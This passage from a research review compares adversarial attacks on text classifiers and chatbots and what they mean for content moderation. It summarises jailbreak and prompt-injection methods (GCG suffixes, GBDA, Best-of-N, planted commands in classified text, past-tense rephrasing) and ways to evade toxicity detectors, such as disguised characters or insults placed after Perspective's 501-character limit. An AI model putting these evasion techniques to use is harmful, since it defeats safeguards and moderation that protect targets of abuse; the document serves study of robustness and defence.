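With a slope of 1, the attacker needs twice as much compute whenever the defender doubles its own, so the success rate stays at 2% if both keep doubling. Now suppose the slope is 0.5, a hypothetical value, and the attacker needs 1 unit of compute to reach 2% when the defender has used 100. If the defender doubles its compute to 200 units, the attacker needs only 2^0.5 = 1.41 units. An attacker who also doubles has 2 units, so the success rate rises above 2%. The defender would have to quadruple its compute to double the amount the attacker needs.

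In the main comparison, on Spam with Pythia, the slope was below 1 for every model size. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage when both sides scale up. Whether an attack takes less compute in absolute terms also depends on k. D and A also measure different things, since D is the compute for training the classifier once and A is the compute for attacking a single text. A spammer who needs a new ending for every message would use A each time, and at a 2% success rate most of those messages would still fail.

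### Would still larger models favour the defender?

Howe and colleagues suggest that increasing model size could eventually shift the advantage from the attacker to the defender. As models get larger, the lines on their plot move up and to the left, so the attacker needs more compute relative to the defender. If this continues, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than training it against attacks, even if the slope for each model stays below 1.

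One attack step and one training step both use compute roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so making a model ten times larger raises both about tenfold. The ratio of attack compute to training compute therefore shifts in the defender's favor only if the larger model needs fewer training rounds or takes more attack steps to fool. Larger Pythia models generally did both. Before adversarial training, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of attack steps to fool, so larger size did not help in the second way.

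The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model. In one of the Pythia experiments, adversarial training used 0.001% as much compute as pretraining. Moving to a Pythia model ten times larger would add nine times the original pretraining compute, or 900,000 times the compute used for that adversarial training. A defender who can download the larger model doesn't have to pretrain it, but still has to run it on every comment.

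The biggest problem is that the slope was even worse for the defender when the attacker used a method or position that the training hadn't covered. Extrapolating from GCG suffixes to larger models is little help in predicting how well those models would resist attacks at the beginning of the text, where the protection failed at every model size.

Before looking at the outcomes, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) registered a plan to reanalyse the released Pythia data. The reanalysis covers eight model sizes on four tasks, but the largest model has only 2.6 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether the trend continues beyond the original range. According to the paper, the study also falls short of its full protocol, which requires a trend to hold under two ways of measuring it.

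Other tests have found that larger models are not always harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three were reward models, which score how good a chatbot's answer is. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences worked better as the models got larger.

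*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports the opposite trend across 21 models, but for a different attack, in which the attacker puts wrong labels on the examples in the prompt and doesn't change the text being classified. Each model's score is the largest share of wrong labels at which its accuracy stays above 70%. A model that can't reach 70% with correct labels therefore scores about zero, which accounts for part of the apparent benefit of size. On sentiment analysis, the models could also ignore the examples and rely on what they had learned in training, which the paper calls "pseudo-robustness".

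### Asking a general model for the label

A prompted model receives its instructions and the text to classify as one stream of words, so an attacker can put instructions in the text. A fine-tuned classifier with a classification head has no instructions to override. Sultana and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, which adds a fake answer and a new command to the text. On hate speech, it fooled Llama-3-70B every time but GPT-4o only 2% of the time. They attribute the difference to OpenAI having trained GPT-4o to prioritize its operator's instructions, an explanation that doesn't depend on model size.

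That training gave no comparable protection against rewriting, which succeeded on 97% of hate-speech texts with GPT-4o and 99% with Llama. These figures probably overstate the errors, because only a language model checked whether the rewritten texts kept their original meaning.

*SEP-Attack* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 on sentiment analysis, using altered texts prepared on other models. All three labelled about 94% to 95% of the original Yelp reviews correctly, and the attack fooled them on 64% to 73% of those correctly labelled reviews. For GPT-3.5, accuracy after the attack would be about 95.0% × (1 − 0.644) = 34%. A prompted general model therefore isn't safe just because the attacker never queried it, although earlier attacks on BERT-era classifiers transferred much less well between models on long reviews. All three models tested are now old, however.

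The most recent evidence on entailment comes from removing words, with no attacker choosing which ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from entailment pairs and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance).

If a model falls from 80% to 60% with three labels, R is 100 × (60 − 33.3) / (80 − 33.3) = 57. These are some of the results, with RoBERTa as a fine-tuned comparison:

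| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | R without nouns | Adversarial NLI accuracy | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

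The two OLMo models were trained on the same data. The larger one was ten points more accurate on the original Adversarial NLI pairs but hardly more stable.

A high R isn't necessarily good. People found many of the pairs with their nouns removed difficult or impossible to label, so a model that still gets them right is probably using the cues that remain, such as negation. To make sure the models hadn't memorized the test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs from text written after September 1, 2026. All eight general models in the study kept more of their performance on pairs in MultiNLI's style than on pairs written without its best-known cues. The advantage reversed when the researchers removed the function words that carry those cues instead of the nouns. General models therefore appear to use the same kind of shortcut that made older entailment classifiers easy to mislead.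 The study didn't test whether an attacker could exploit this shortcut by adding a word like "nobody".

The deletions also pushed models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs, compared with 52% before. Correcting for this preference raised its R from 22 to 49, so a large part of its apparent loss came from a shifted decision rule. If a toxicity detector shifted in the same way on strange text, it could miss toxic content or flag harmless content, depending on which label it favoured.

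*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) replaced words in entailment pairs in several languages and found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was much more stable in English than in the other languages.

### Newer models and indirect insults

Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harder to Defend*, tested newer models as detectors of toxic Chinese text. They trained a model to write insults, used reinforcement learning to make the insults more indirect, and then disguised some of the characters with emoji, similar-sounding characters and other substitutions. One indirect insult says that someone's keyboard is "probably busier than his brain". These are the shares of toxic texts that each model labelled safe:

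| Detector | Five public data sets | Generated insults | More indirect | Also disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% to 62% | 55.9% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% to 55% | 55.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% to 68% | 70.9% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% to 32% | 34.2% | 41.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% to 43% | 32.6% | 44.8% | 46.7% |

Kang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures include texts that the detector would have missed anyway. The models already missed many of the unaltered toxic posts in the public data. Making the insults more indirect raised the miss rate by about nine percentage points, averaged over these five models and two commercial moderation services, while disguising the characters raised it by only one. These detectors had more trouble recognising implied insults than reading unusual spellings.

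Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, missed far fewer of the final texts than GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini. Kang and colleagues point out that it and DeepSeek-R1 are more centred on Chinese, which could explain the difference. Qwen3-8B may also flag more text of every kind, which miss rates don't measure. The results are weak evidence that smaller models are better, but they show that a recent general model can miss most of the indirect abuse in a test set.

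### Does reasoning before answering help?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and its developer can let it write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra computation helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. In one set of tests, the models solved arithmetic problems that came with a marked passage they had to ignore. An attacker used the passage to try to make them answer 42. With enough reasoning, the success rates of most of these attacks fell towards zero, although neither model had been trained against them.

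Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% of the time at the highest.

Longer reasoning helped little when the rule was ambiguous. An attacker could rephrase a harmful request until its purpose was no longer obvious, and then even people disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. Toxicity detection has the same difficulty, since more reasoning can't settle whether a softened insult is still toxic. Reasoning should help more with sentiment and entailment, which have clearer labels, but the study didn't test this because its only classification task used images.

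Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that makes a model reason less, and o1-mini was considerably more vulnerable to it than o1-preview.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions when it could write 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The paper's main objection is that longer visible reasoning is more likely to reveal something harmful. If each token has even a small probability p of doing so, the probability that at least one of L tokens does is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, which approaches 1 as L grows.

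A harmful word in the reasoning matters less for a classifier, because the website acts only on the label. But an attacker who could see the reasoning would learn why the classifier flagged a text. Sultana and colleagues' attack has to get that explanation from another language model.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that reasoning helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input. In their tests on models that read images, instructions to ignore the attack helped a model with extensive adversarial training, but not one without any. If the same holds for text, a classifier would need both adversarial training and reasoning.

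There is little direct evidence on text classification. Grok 4.7, the only model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much of its performance on Adversarial NLI as on MultiNLI, while every other system lost far more on Adversarial NLI. But this result comes from one model tested on 400 pairs per task. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, missed the fewest of Kang and colleagues' final insults, though this may be because of its Chinese training.

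None of these studies runs a search such as TextFooler or GCG against a general model released in 2026. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were tested on text with deleted and shuffled words. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on insults written by a model that had learned to evade the older GPT-4o-mini, so an attacker who tailored the text to these three newer models would probably fool them more often. None of the tests includes later models from the same companies.

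## How does a small output space change the problem compared with text generation?

A sentiment classifier outputs only "positive" or "negative", while a chatbot can output almost any text. The set of all outputs a model can produce, called its output space, affects how attackers search for attacks, how researchers count successful ones and what defenders can prove. Most of these tasks are easier with a small output space, but classifiers still aren't robust.

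### Two definitions of failure

Let s_k(x) be the score that a classifier gives to label k on a text x, and let y be the correct label. An attack fools the classifier with an allowed text x′ if

max over k ≠ y of s_k(x′) > s_y(x′).

An attack succeeds if any wrong label outscores the right one. Against a toxicity detector, it succeeds if a toxic comment scores below the decision threshold.

A text generator G turns a prompt x into a whole response, G(x). The model's own scores don't show whether that response is a failure, so researchers need a judge J, a person or program that returns 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 for an acceptable one. The attack succeeds if

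J(G(x′)) = 1.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) use this definition with a toxicity check as the judge. If the generator picks its words partly at random, they suggest requiring the probability of an unacceptable response to exceed some small number ε.

An entailment classifier has three possible outputs. A generator with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000²⁰ (about 10⁹⁴) different 20-token strings, and most real responses are longer.

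The difficulty of an attack depends less on the number of possible outputs than on the share of them that count as a failure. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked models that translate or summarise text. They argue that classifiers should be much easier to attack, because a text generator has an almost infinite number of possible outputs and the attacker may want one particular string. But they left out attacks that only have to change the output, since their method could easily succeed at that 100% of the time. By that standard a generator is easier to attack than a classifier, because the attack succeeds if even one word of the response changes, such as "the" to "a".

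A generator also writes its response one token at a time, and each choice is a classification with about 50,000 labels. Schwinn and colleagues write the probability of a response r₁, r₂, …, r_T as the product

p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × p(r_T | x, r₁, …, r_T₋₁).

An attacker who only cares about the first few tokens therefore faces a few classification problems, not 10⁹⁴ possible strings.

### What a short list of labels makes easier

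A program can check whether an attack has flipped a classifier's label by comparing two labels, so an attack like TextFooler can test hundreds of candidates without human help. It is harder to check whether an attack on a text generator has succeeded. Carlini and colleagues counted a response as toxic if it contained a chosen toxic word anywhere. In one response that met this criterion, the chatbot Vicuna produced the swear word, then wrote that it was kidding and politely offered to help. Schwinn and colleagues describe a wider grey area between refusals, willing but wrong answers, and explicitly harmful ones.

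A classifier's output can be checked automatically, but people still have to judge whether an altered review deserves its original label. In sentiment analysis the difficult judgement is about the input, while in text generation it is usually about the output.

A short list of labels also gives the attacker a single quantity to minimise. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, use the margin loss,

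max(s_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of s_k(x′) + κ, 0),

where κ is the lead that the wrong label should have. Suppose a positive review has raw scores of 4 for positive and 1 for negative, and κ is 3. The loss is 4 − 1 + 3 = 6, and it reaches zero once "negative" leads by 3.

A text generator responds to a prompt by making a series of discrete choices, and a judge then assesses the response. Carlini and colleagues point out that computing a gradient through the judge would require a separate forward pass for every token of the response. They instead maximise the probability that the response begins with a chosen harmful string, which takes only one forward pass. If the string has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, its overall probability is 0.072, and raising the first to 0.5 increases this to 0.36. This method works because the models they studied usually continued in a harmful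 way after a harmful start. The string's probability is still an imperfect measure of harm, because a response can begin with the string and turn harmless, as Vicuna's did, or be harmful without it.

An attack on a classifier with two labels has only one wrong answer to aim for. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists several goals for attacks on models that produce sequences, such as changing one particular word of the output, changing every word, or making chosen words appear anywhere. Cheng and colleagues wrote a separate loss for each of the last two. To make a keyword appear, their attack measures how far the keyword's score is below the leading word's at each position of the output, and tries to close the smallest gap. If the gaps at three positions are 4.0, 1.5 and 3.2, it works on the second. With several keywords, the attack also has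 to stop two of them from competing for the same position.

Distance between outputs is harder to define for strings than for labels, because two labels are either the same or different, while two strings can differ in many ways. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, an English sentence says that a policeman is helping protesters, and changing one word of the German translation from "hilft" to "verhaftet" makes him arrest them instead. Measured by the number of changed words, this difference is tiny, while two polite refusals with different wording are far apart. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that researchers have to rely on human judgement or on other models to compare the meanings. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018) looks for whole responses with a clearly malicious meaning, which avoids the need to measure distance.

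Defenders benefit from a short list of labels too. Randomised smoothing relies on counting votes for each label, but free-text responses to many altered prompts would rarely match word for word, so a judge would have to group them before they could be counted. A short list of labels also makes it easier to see how much a defence reduces a classifier's usefulness. A toxicity detector that flags everything will have poor clean accuracy on any balanced test set. A chatbot that refuses everything is safe but useless, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that measuring the loss of usefulness is difficult because people use chatbots for an open-ended range of tasks.

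### Which texts may the attacker submit?

An attack on a sentiment classifier alters a particular review but must leave its correct label unchanged. This requirement also applies to a universal trigger, which is the same for every text.

No such rule applies when the output should never appear, such as instructions for building explosives. Those instructions are unacceptable whatever the prompt, so the attacker can write any prompt. Rando and colleagues describe this as a shift from constraints that depend on the input to constraints that don't, and note that it leaves researchers without an obvious way to compare attacks. The shift also makes it unclear which successes are interesting, since asking a chatbot to repeat a harmful text may produce that text without revealing a new weakness.

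In image classification, researchers can check a test of a defence by letting the attacker change the image without limit. The attacker can then substitute a different image, so a defence that still seems to hold suggests the test is flawed. Schwinn and colleagues write that this check doesn't carry over to chatbots, because even unconstrained attacks couldn't break them without considerable manual effort.

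Some researchers think that the shift from classification to text generation makes defence simpler. In the example Rando and colleagues use to explain this argument, an image classifier must answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat, so the defender can't just ban the answer, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms and that an attacker can divide a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so a ban on an idea is much harder to specify than a ban on a string.

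Attacks on classifiers with few labels don't always have to stay close to an original text. A toxicity detector may have only two labels, but a troll who writes abuse from scratch has no original to preserve. In this respect, content moderation is closer to the chatbot problem than to sentiment analysis.

### One attack in both settings

Guo and colleagues' gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) is one of the few methods that researchers have tried on both classifiers and generators. It searches for a probability for each vocabulary token at each position, from which it can draw many altered texts, whereas most attacks search for a single altered text.

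The attack begins with nearly all the probability on the original tokens. At each step it samples mixtures of tokens, in a way that keeps the calculation differentiable, and gives the model the weighted averages of their embeddings. It then uses the gradient to reduce

margin loss + λ₁ × implausibility + λ₂ × dissimilarity.

Implausibility is measured by how unlikely the token sequence is under a language model. Dissimilarity is 1 minus BERTScore, which compares the two texts using contextual embeddings. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these penalties. After 100 steps, GBDA draws up to 100 actual texts and stops when the classifier mislabels one.

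On IMDB film reviews, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 93.0% to 3.0%. It worked about as well on GPT-2, a 2019 language model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier. Some of its successes on entailment are doubtful, as with other attacks. In one pair, the premise is that pesticide levels should not exceed certain official values. GBDA changed the hypothesis from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier switched from contradiction to entailment. The altered hypothesis no longer clearly contradicts the premise, so the switch is at least partly justified.

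Carlini and colleagues tried GBDA on three generators: GPT-2, the chat model LLaMA, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid harmful output. Each test consisted of a harmless conversation and a toxic phrase of one to three tokens that the attacker wanted the model to produce. The attacker could add 30 tokens either before or after the user's question. Here are the results beside those for GPT-2 as a classifier:

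| Model and task | Goal | GBDA's result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, classifying Yelp reviews | Any wrong label | Accuracy falls from 97.8% to 2.9% |
| GPT-2, classifying IMDB reviews | Any wrong label | Accuracy falls from 93.8% to 7.6% |
| GPT-2, generating | A chosen toxic phrase | 12% success before the question, 16% after |
| LLaMA, generating | A chosen toxic phrase | 1% before, 10% after |
| Vicuna, generating | A chosen toxic phrase | 0% before, 1% after |

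The fall on IMDB amounts to a success rate of about 92%, compared with 12% to 16% when GPT-2 generated text. But the attacks also differed in ways other than the output space. The classifier attack could replace any token of the review and only had to flip the label. The generator attack had to use 30 tokens to elicit a specific phrase that was initially very unlikely. It also couldn't change the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which always separated the attacker's tokens from the response. However, the generator attack did not have to preserve the meaning of an existing text, which should have made it easier.

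GBDA's weakness as an attack was also part of the problem. Another attack, ARCA, succeeded against GPT-2 67% of the time when its tokens came before the question and 84% when they came after, but only 6% and 8% of the time against Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues then tested both attacks on cases known to have a solution. They tried up to a million token sequences per case to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a rare next token, then checked whether the attacks could also find such an input. GBDA solved 3.1% of the cases, and 9.5% when it could use ten times as many tokens. ARCA solved 11.1% and 30.6%. Because these attacks often miss solutions that exist, their failure against a model doesn't show that the model is robust.

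Results with images provide more evidence that the large output space was not the main obstacle. Carlini and colleagues attacked chatbots that accept pictures, including one built on Vicuna, by adjusting pixels instead of adding tokens, and got the toxic output they wanted 100% of the time. These chatbots could still produce as many different strings as a text-only model, but the attacker could follow the gradient through continuous pixel values. GBDA worked well on discrete text when the output was a label. Text attacks on generators therefore seem to be difficult because they combine a discrete input with a very specific goal.

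Carlini and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that better text attacks would succeed against such models, and later work supports this. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2024 study that reached success rates near 100% by combining prompts written by people with automated optimisation. Rando and colleagues accept that newer chatbots are generally harder to attack, but write that most can still produce harmful output under attack and that people still find the strongest attacks. For image classifiers, by contrast, automated attacks were the strongest. GBDA's failures in 2023 reflect the limits of the search methods of the time more than the robustness of generators.

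### When a judge restores two labels

Researchers could in principle measure attacks on text generators as they measure attacks on classifiers, by using a judge to label each response acceptable or unacceptable. However, the judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes affect the results.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured these mistakes using responses from four chatbots to five kinds of attack. One automated judge flagged responses as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses. They agreed that 1,437 (22%) were harmful, so the other 78% were false alarms.

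The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these responses. For one judge and one chatbot, the probability that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Random guessing would give 0.5, so choosing a better threshold would not have helped much. The judges probably perform better in ordinary use, because one judge had already labeled every response in this sample harmful. The sample therefore contained few plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

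False alarms matter most when an attacker can try many times. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and collects up to 10,000 responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful. Over 10,000 independent attempts, it would raise about ten false alarms, and the attack would almost certainly appear to succeed even if the chatbot never gave a harmful answer.

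*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. With a precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 90% would become about 20%. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. But people labelled only flagged responses, so the correction removes false alarms without adding the harmful responses that the judge missed.

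The paper also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each harmful request. If each response independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the probability that at least one of five is harmful is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. Adding judges helps less, because they often agree on the same wrong answer. In some cases, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels.

A judge can also make a particular defence look better than it is. Developers often protect a chatbot with an output filter, a classifier that blocks harmful responses. Rando and colleagues warn that if the filter resembles the judge, the defence can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful responses as the judge. Schwinn and colleagues still count such filters as an advantage for defenders of chatbots over defenders of image classifiers. A paragraph of text can be inspected for signs of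 an attack, unlike a class label. But the filter is itself a text classifier, so an attacker may be able to evade it by steering the chatbot towards wording that the filter scores as harmless.

Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, even with only two labels to choose from. The contrast between clear labels in classification and vague judgements of generated text is therefore more accurate for film reviews than for abuse.

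Clear labels have not led to robust models either. TextFooler fooled BERT on most IMDB reviews, although the task has two labels that people rarely dispute. Rando and colleagues note that for images, resistance to tiny pixel changes is still largely unsolved after a decade of research. But precise definitions did allow researchers to discover that many proposed defences didn't work. Schwinn and colleagues argue that the same could happen with chatbots if researchers studied narrower problems, such as whether an attack can make a model use a slur or reveal a secret key. A program could check either result without judging harm in general.

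Schwinn and colleagues also raise the main objection to their proposal, that a defence may solve the narrow problem and still fail in use. People found they could get past the safeguards of most leading chatbots by putting a harmful request in the past tense or asking politely, and automated attacks had not revealed either weakness.

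## What do these failures imply for content moderation?

On most websites, a toxicity detector is one stage of a longer moderation process. How much harm its failures cause depends on how the site uses the score, how many people try to evade the detector, and who finds the mistakes afterwards.

### From score to appeal

In a typical moderation pipeline, a detector scores each new post and the site compares the score with one or more thresholds. Depending on the result, the site publishes the post, removes it, warns the author or sends it to a human moderator. The author can appeal, and readers can report abuse that was published.

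Sites that use Perspective involve human moderators at different stages, as two examples in a Jigsaw press release show (Jigsaw, 2021). The New York Times used Perspective's scores to decide which comments its moderators should read first and to approve those most likely to pass. The gaming platform FACEIT used the scores to warn or ban players, who could then appeal to a human moderator. A disguised insult with a low score could therefore appear in the Times without a moderator reading it, while a harmless message with a high score could get a FACEIT player banned.

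In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions, first through the platform's own complaints procedure and then before an out-of-court body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about posts that a platform left up as well as posts it removed, so targets of abuse can use it too (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions inside the platforms and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. People mostly appeal decisions they think are mistaken, so this 30% is not the error rate for all moderation decisions.

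### Why an attack success rate is not a miss rate

A hypothetical platform has 10 million posts, of which 1%, or 100,000, are toxic. Its detector catches 90% of the toxic posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it misses 10,000 toxic posts and flags 99,000 harmless ones.

Now suppose that a fifth of the toxic posts are disguised, and that the disguise works on 70% of those the detector would otherwise have caught. Of the 20,000 disguised posts, the detector would have caught 18,000, and 12,600 of these now escape. The total missed rises from 10,000 to 22,600. If r is the share of toxic posts that the detector catches in their original form, a the share that authors alter, and s the attack success rate, then

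miss rate = (1 − r) + r × a × s = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.226.

A laboratory test of an attack estimates only s. With the same s of 70%, the platform would miss 13,150 toxic posts if authors altered 5% of them and 73,000 if they altered all of them. (The formula assumes that the altered posts were no easier or harder to catch than the others to begin with.)

The value of s measured in the laboratory may also be wrong for the platform. TextFooler makes hundreds of queries and receives a score for each, while a commenter on a site running Talk gets one warning and one chance to rewrite, which should make s lower. But people can copy each other's tricks, and someone who has learned a spelling that reliably evades the classifier needs no queries.

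*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) mentions other ways platforms deal with abuse, including user reports, later sweeps through published content and actions against whole accounts. If these caught half of the 22,600 missed posts, 11,300 would stay up, and the rest would still have been online for a while. A count of missed posts is therefore a poor measure of harm without the number of people who saw them.

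### What a lower threshold costs

The platform could respond to evasion by lowering its threshold. Suppose that this has the following effects, again with invented numbers:

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts caught in their original form | 90% | 95% |
| Success rate of the disguise | 70% | 50% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1% | 3% |
| Toxic posts missed | 22,600 | 14,500 |
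| Harmless posts flagged, in number | 99,000 | 297,000 |
| All flagged posts | 176,400 | 382,500 |

The lower threshold catches 8,100 more toxic posts and flags 198,000 more harmless ones, or about 24 for each additional catch. The platform has 99 harmless posts for every toxic one, so a rise of two percentage points in the false-alarm rate affects far more posts than a large improvement in detection.

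If moderators read every flagged post and spend 30 seconds on each, their work grows from 1,470 hours to about 3,190. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, it takes down three times as many harmless ones. Many sites could instead use two thresholds, removing posts above the higher one and sending those between the two to a moderator. This prevents some wrongful removals, but moderators still have to read the extra posts, and people who post harmless content may have to wait for a decision.

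Meta tried to reduce its false alarms in 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that progress in reducing mistakes continued that quarter "with more targeted deployment of automated systems". That progress may not have lasted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the number of false positives more than doubled in the fourth quarter, though the rate of mistakes otherwise held steady. Using automation more sparingly also tends to leave more abuse online, unless the detector has improved.

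### Who bears the errors

A missed post harms the person it attacks, who may also have to read it to report it. These misses are unevenly distributed. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. At Talk's default threshold of 0.8, the English insult would trigger a warning and the Hindi one would not. A single word is weak evidence about a whole language, but a Hindi speaker would not have needed to disguise this insult to avoid the warning.

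Toxicity detectors can wrongly flag the ordinary language of some groups as abuse. Studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so a site that uses the same threshold for every language moderates German text more strictly. Researchers can measure these differences but can't trace their cause, because Jigsaw did not document in enough detail who labelled the training data or what instructions they followed.

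An average error rate can hide such a difference. Suppose that 200,000 of the invented platform's 9.9 million harmless posts are in a dialect, and that the detector flags 4% of them, or 8,000. If it also flags 91,000 of the other 9.7 million, the overall rate is still 1%, but harmless posts in the dialect are more than four times as likely to be flagged as the others. Lowering the threshold to catch evasion could widen the gap in absolute terms, because harmless posts that already score high would be flagged first.

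Appeals correct only some of these errors. Agarwal and colleagues point out that groups that appeal less get less protection from any check that relies on appeals.

Detection also burdens reviewers, who read what the detector flags. Jigsaw said in a press release that the Portuguese media company Cofina needed 60% less human moderation after it adopted Perspective, saving at least two hours a day. This is a company's own claim, and it measures time rather than how the remaining work affects moderators. The EU's reporting template, described below, requires platforms to describe the training and the mental and physical support they give moderators, but its fields on moderators don't include the number of abusive posts each person reads or any measure of harm.

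### When many sites share one detector

By early 2021, Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb. When sites share a detector, an alteration that lowers a comment's score on one of them lowers it on all of them. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that its published documentation omitted. On any site that submitted long comments without splitting them, someone who knew this could have hidden an insult from the detector by putting it after 501 harmless characters.

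Sites that use Jigsaw's Perspective API also depend on Jigsaw to keep it running. Jigsaw will do so until December 31, 2026, but it stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February and offers no direct help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen.

There is no single successor. Hartmann and colleagues assess the main alternatives and find problems with each:

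| Alternative | What it offers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open model covering seven languages | Trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free service with 13 fixed categories | The model behind the name can change without users knowing |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models that take a written policy as part of the input | The definition depends on whoever writes the policy, and sites rarely track versions of it |

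Discourse, a forum software company, recommends that its users switch from Perspective to its plugin for general language models, citing greater flexibility and lower costs. That flexibility brings the risk, described earlier, that a post contains instructions to the model moderating it.

A site that switches from Perspective to another detector also can't keep its old threshold, because a score of 0.8 from the new detector doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from Perspective. The site would have to run the new detector on a sample of its own comments, have people label them, and choose a threshold based on how many misses and false alarms each one produces. It could also alter comments from the same sample to test the detector's robustness. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, so other detectors can still be compared with Perspective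 after it closes, but public data sets may not resemble a particular site's comments.

Switching to a language model may not remove Perspective's biases either, because the model's training data may have been filtered with Perspective. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this. According to Hartmann and colleagues, such filtering disproportionately removes text in African-American English and text about LGBTQIA+ people, which leaves the models worse at understanding both.

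The closure could still make evasion harder if it leads sites to choose different detectors, because a trick that works on one would be less likely to work everywhere. If most sites move to the same few language models, they will share weaknesses again.

### What platforms must disclose in the EU

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these down by official EU language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) specifies three measures: accuracy, precision (the share of removed posts that deserved removal) and recall (the share of violating posts that the system removed). Platforms must explain how they calculated these measures and should, "where possible", describe how errors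 vary between groups, such as demographic categories. The instructions for these measures don't require platforms to test their systems on deliberately altered posts.

Accuracy is nearly useless for detecting evasion, because most posts are harmless. On the hypothetical platform, disguised posts raise the number of missed toxic posts from 10,000 to 22,600, yet accuracy falls only from 98.9% to 98.8%. A detector that flagged nothing would score 99.0%. Recall is much more informative because it falls from 90% to 77.4%.

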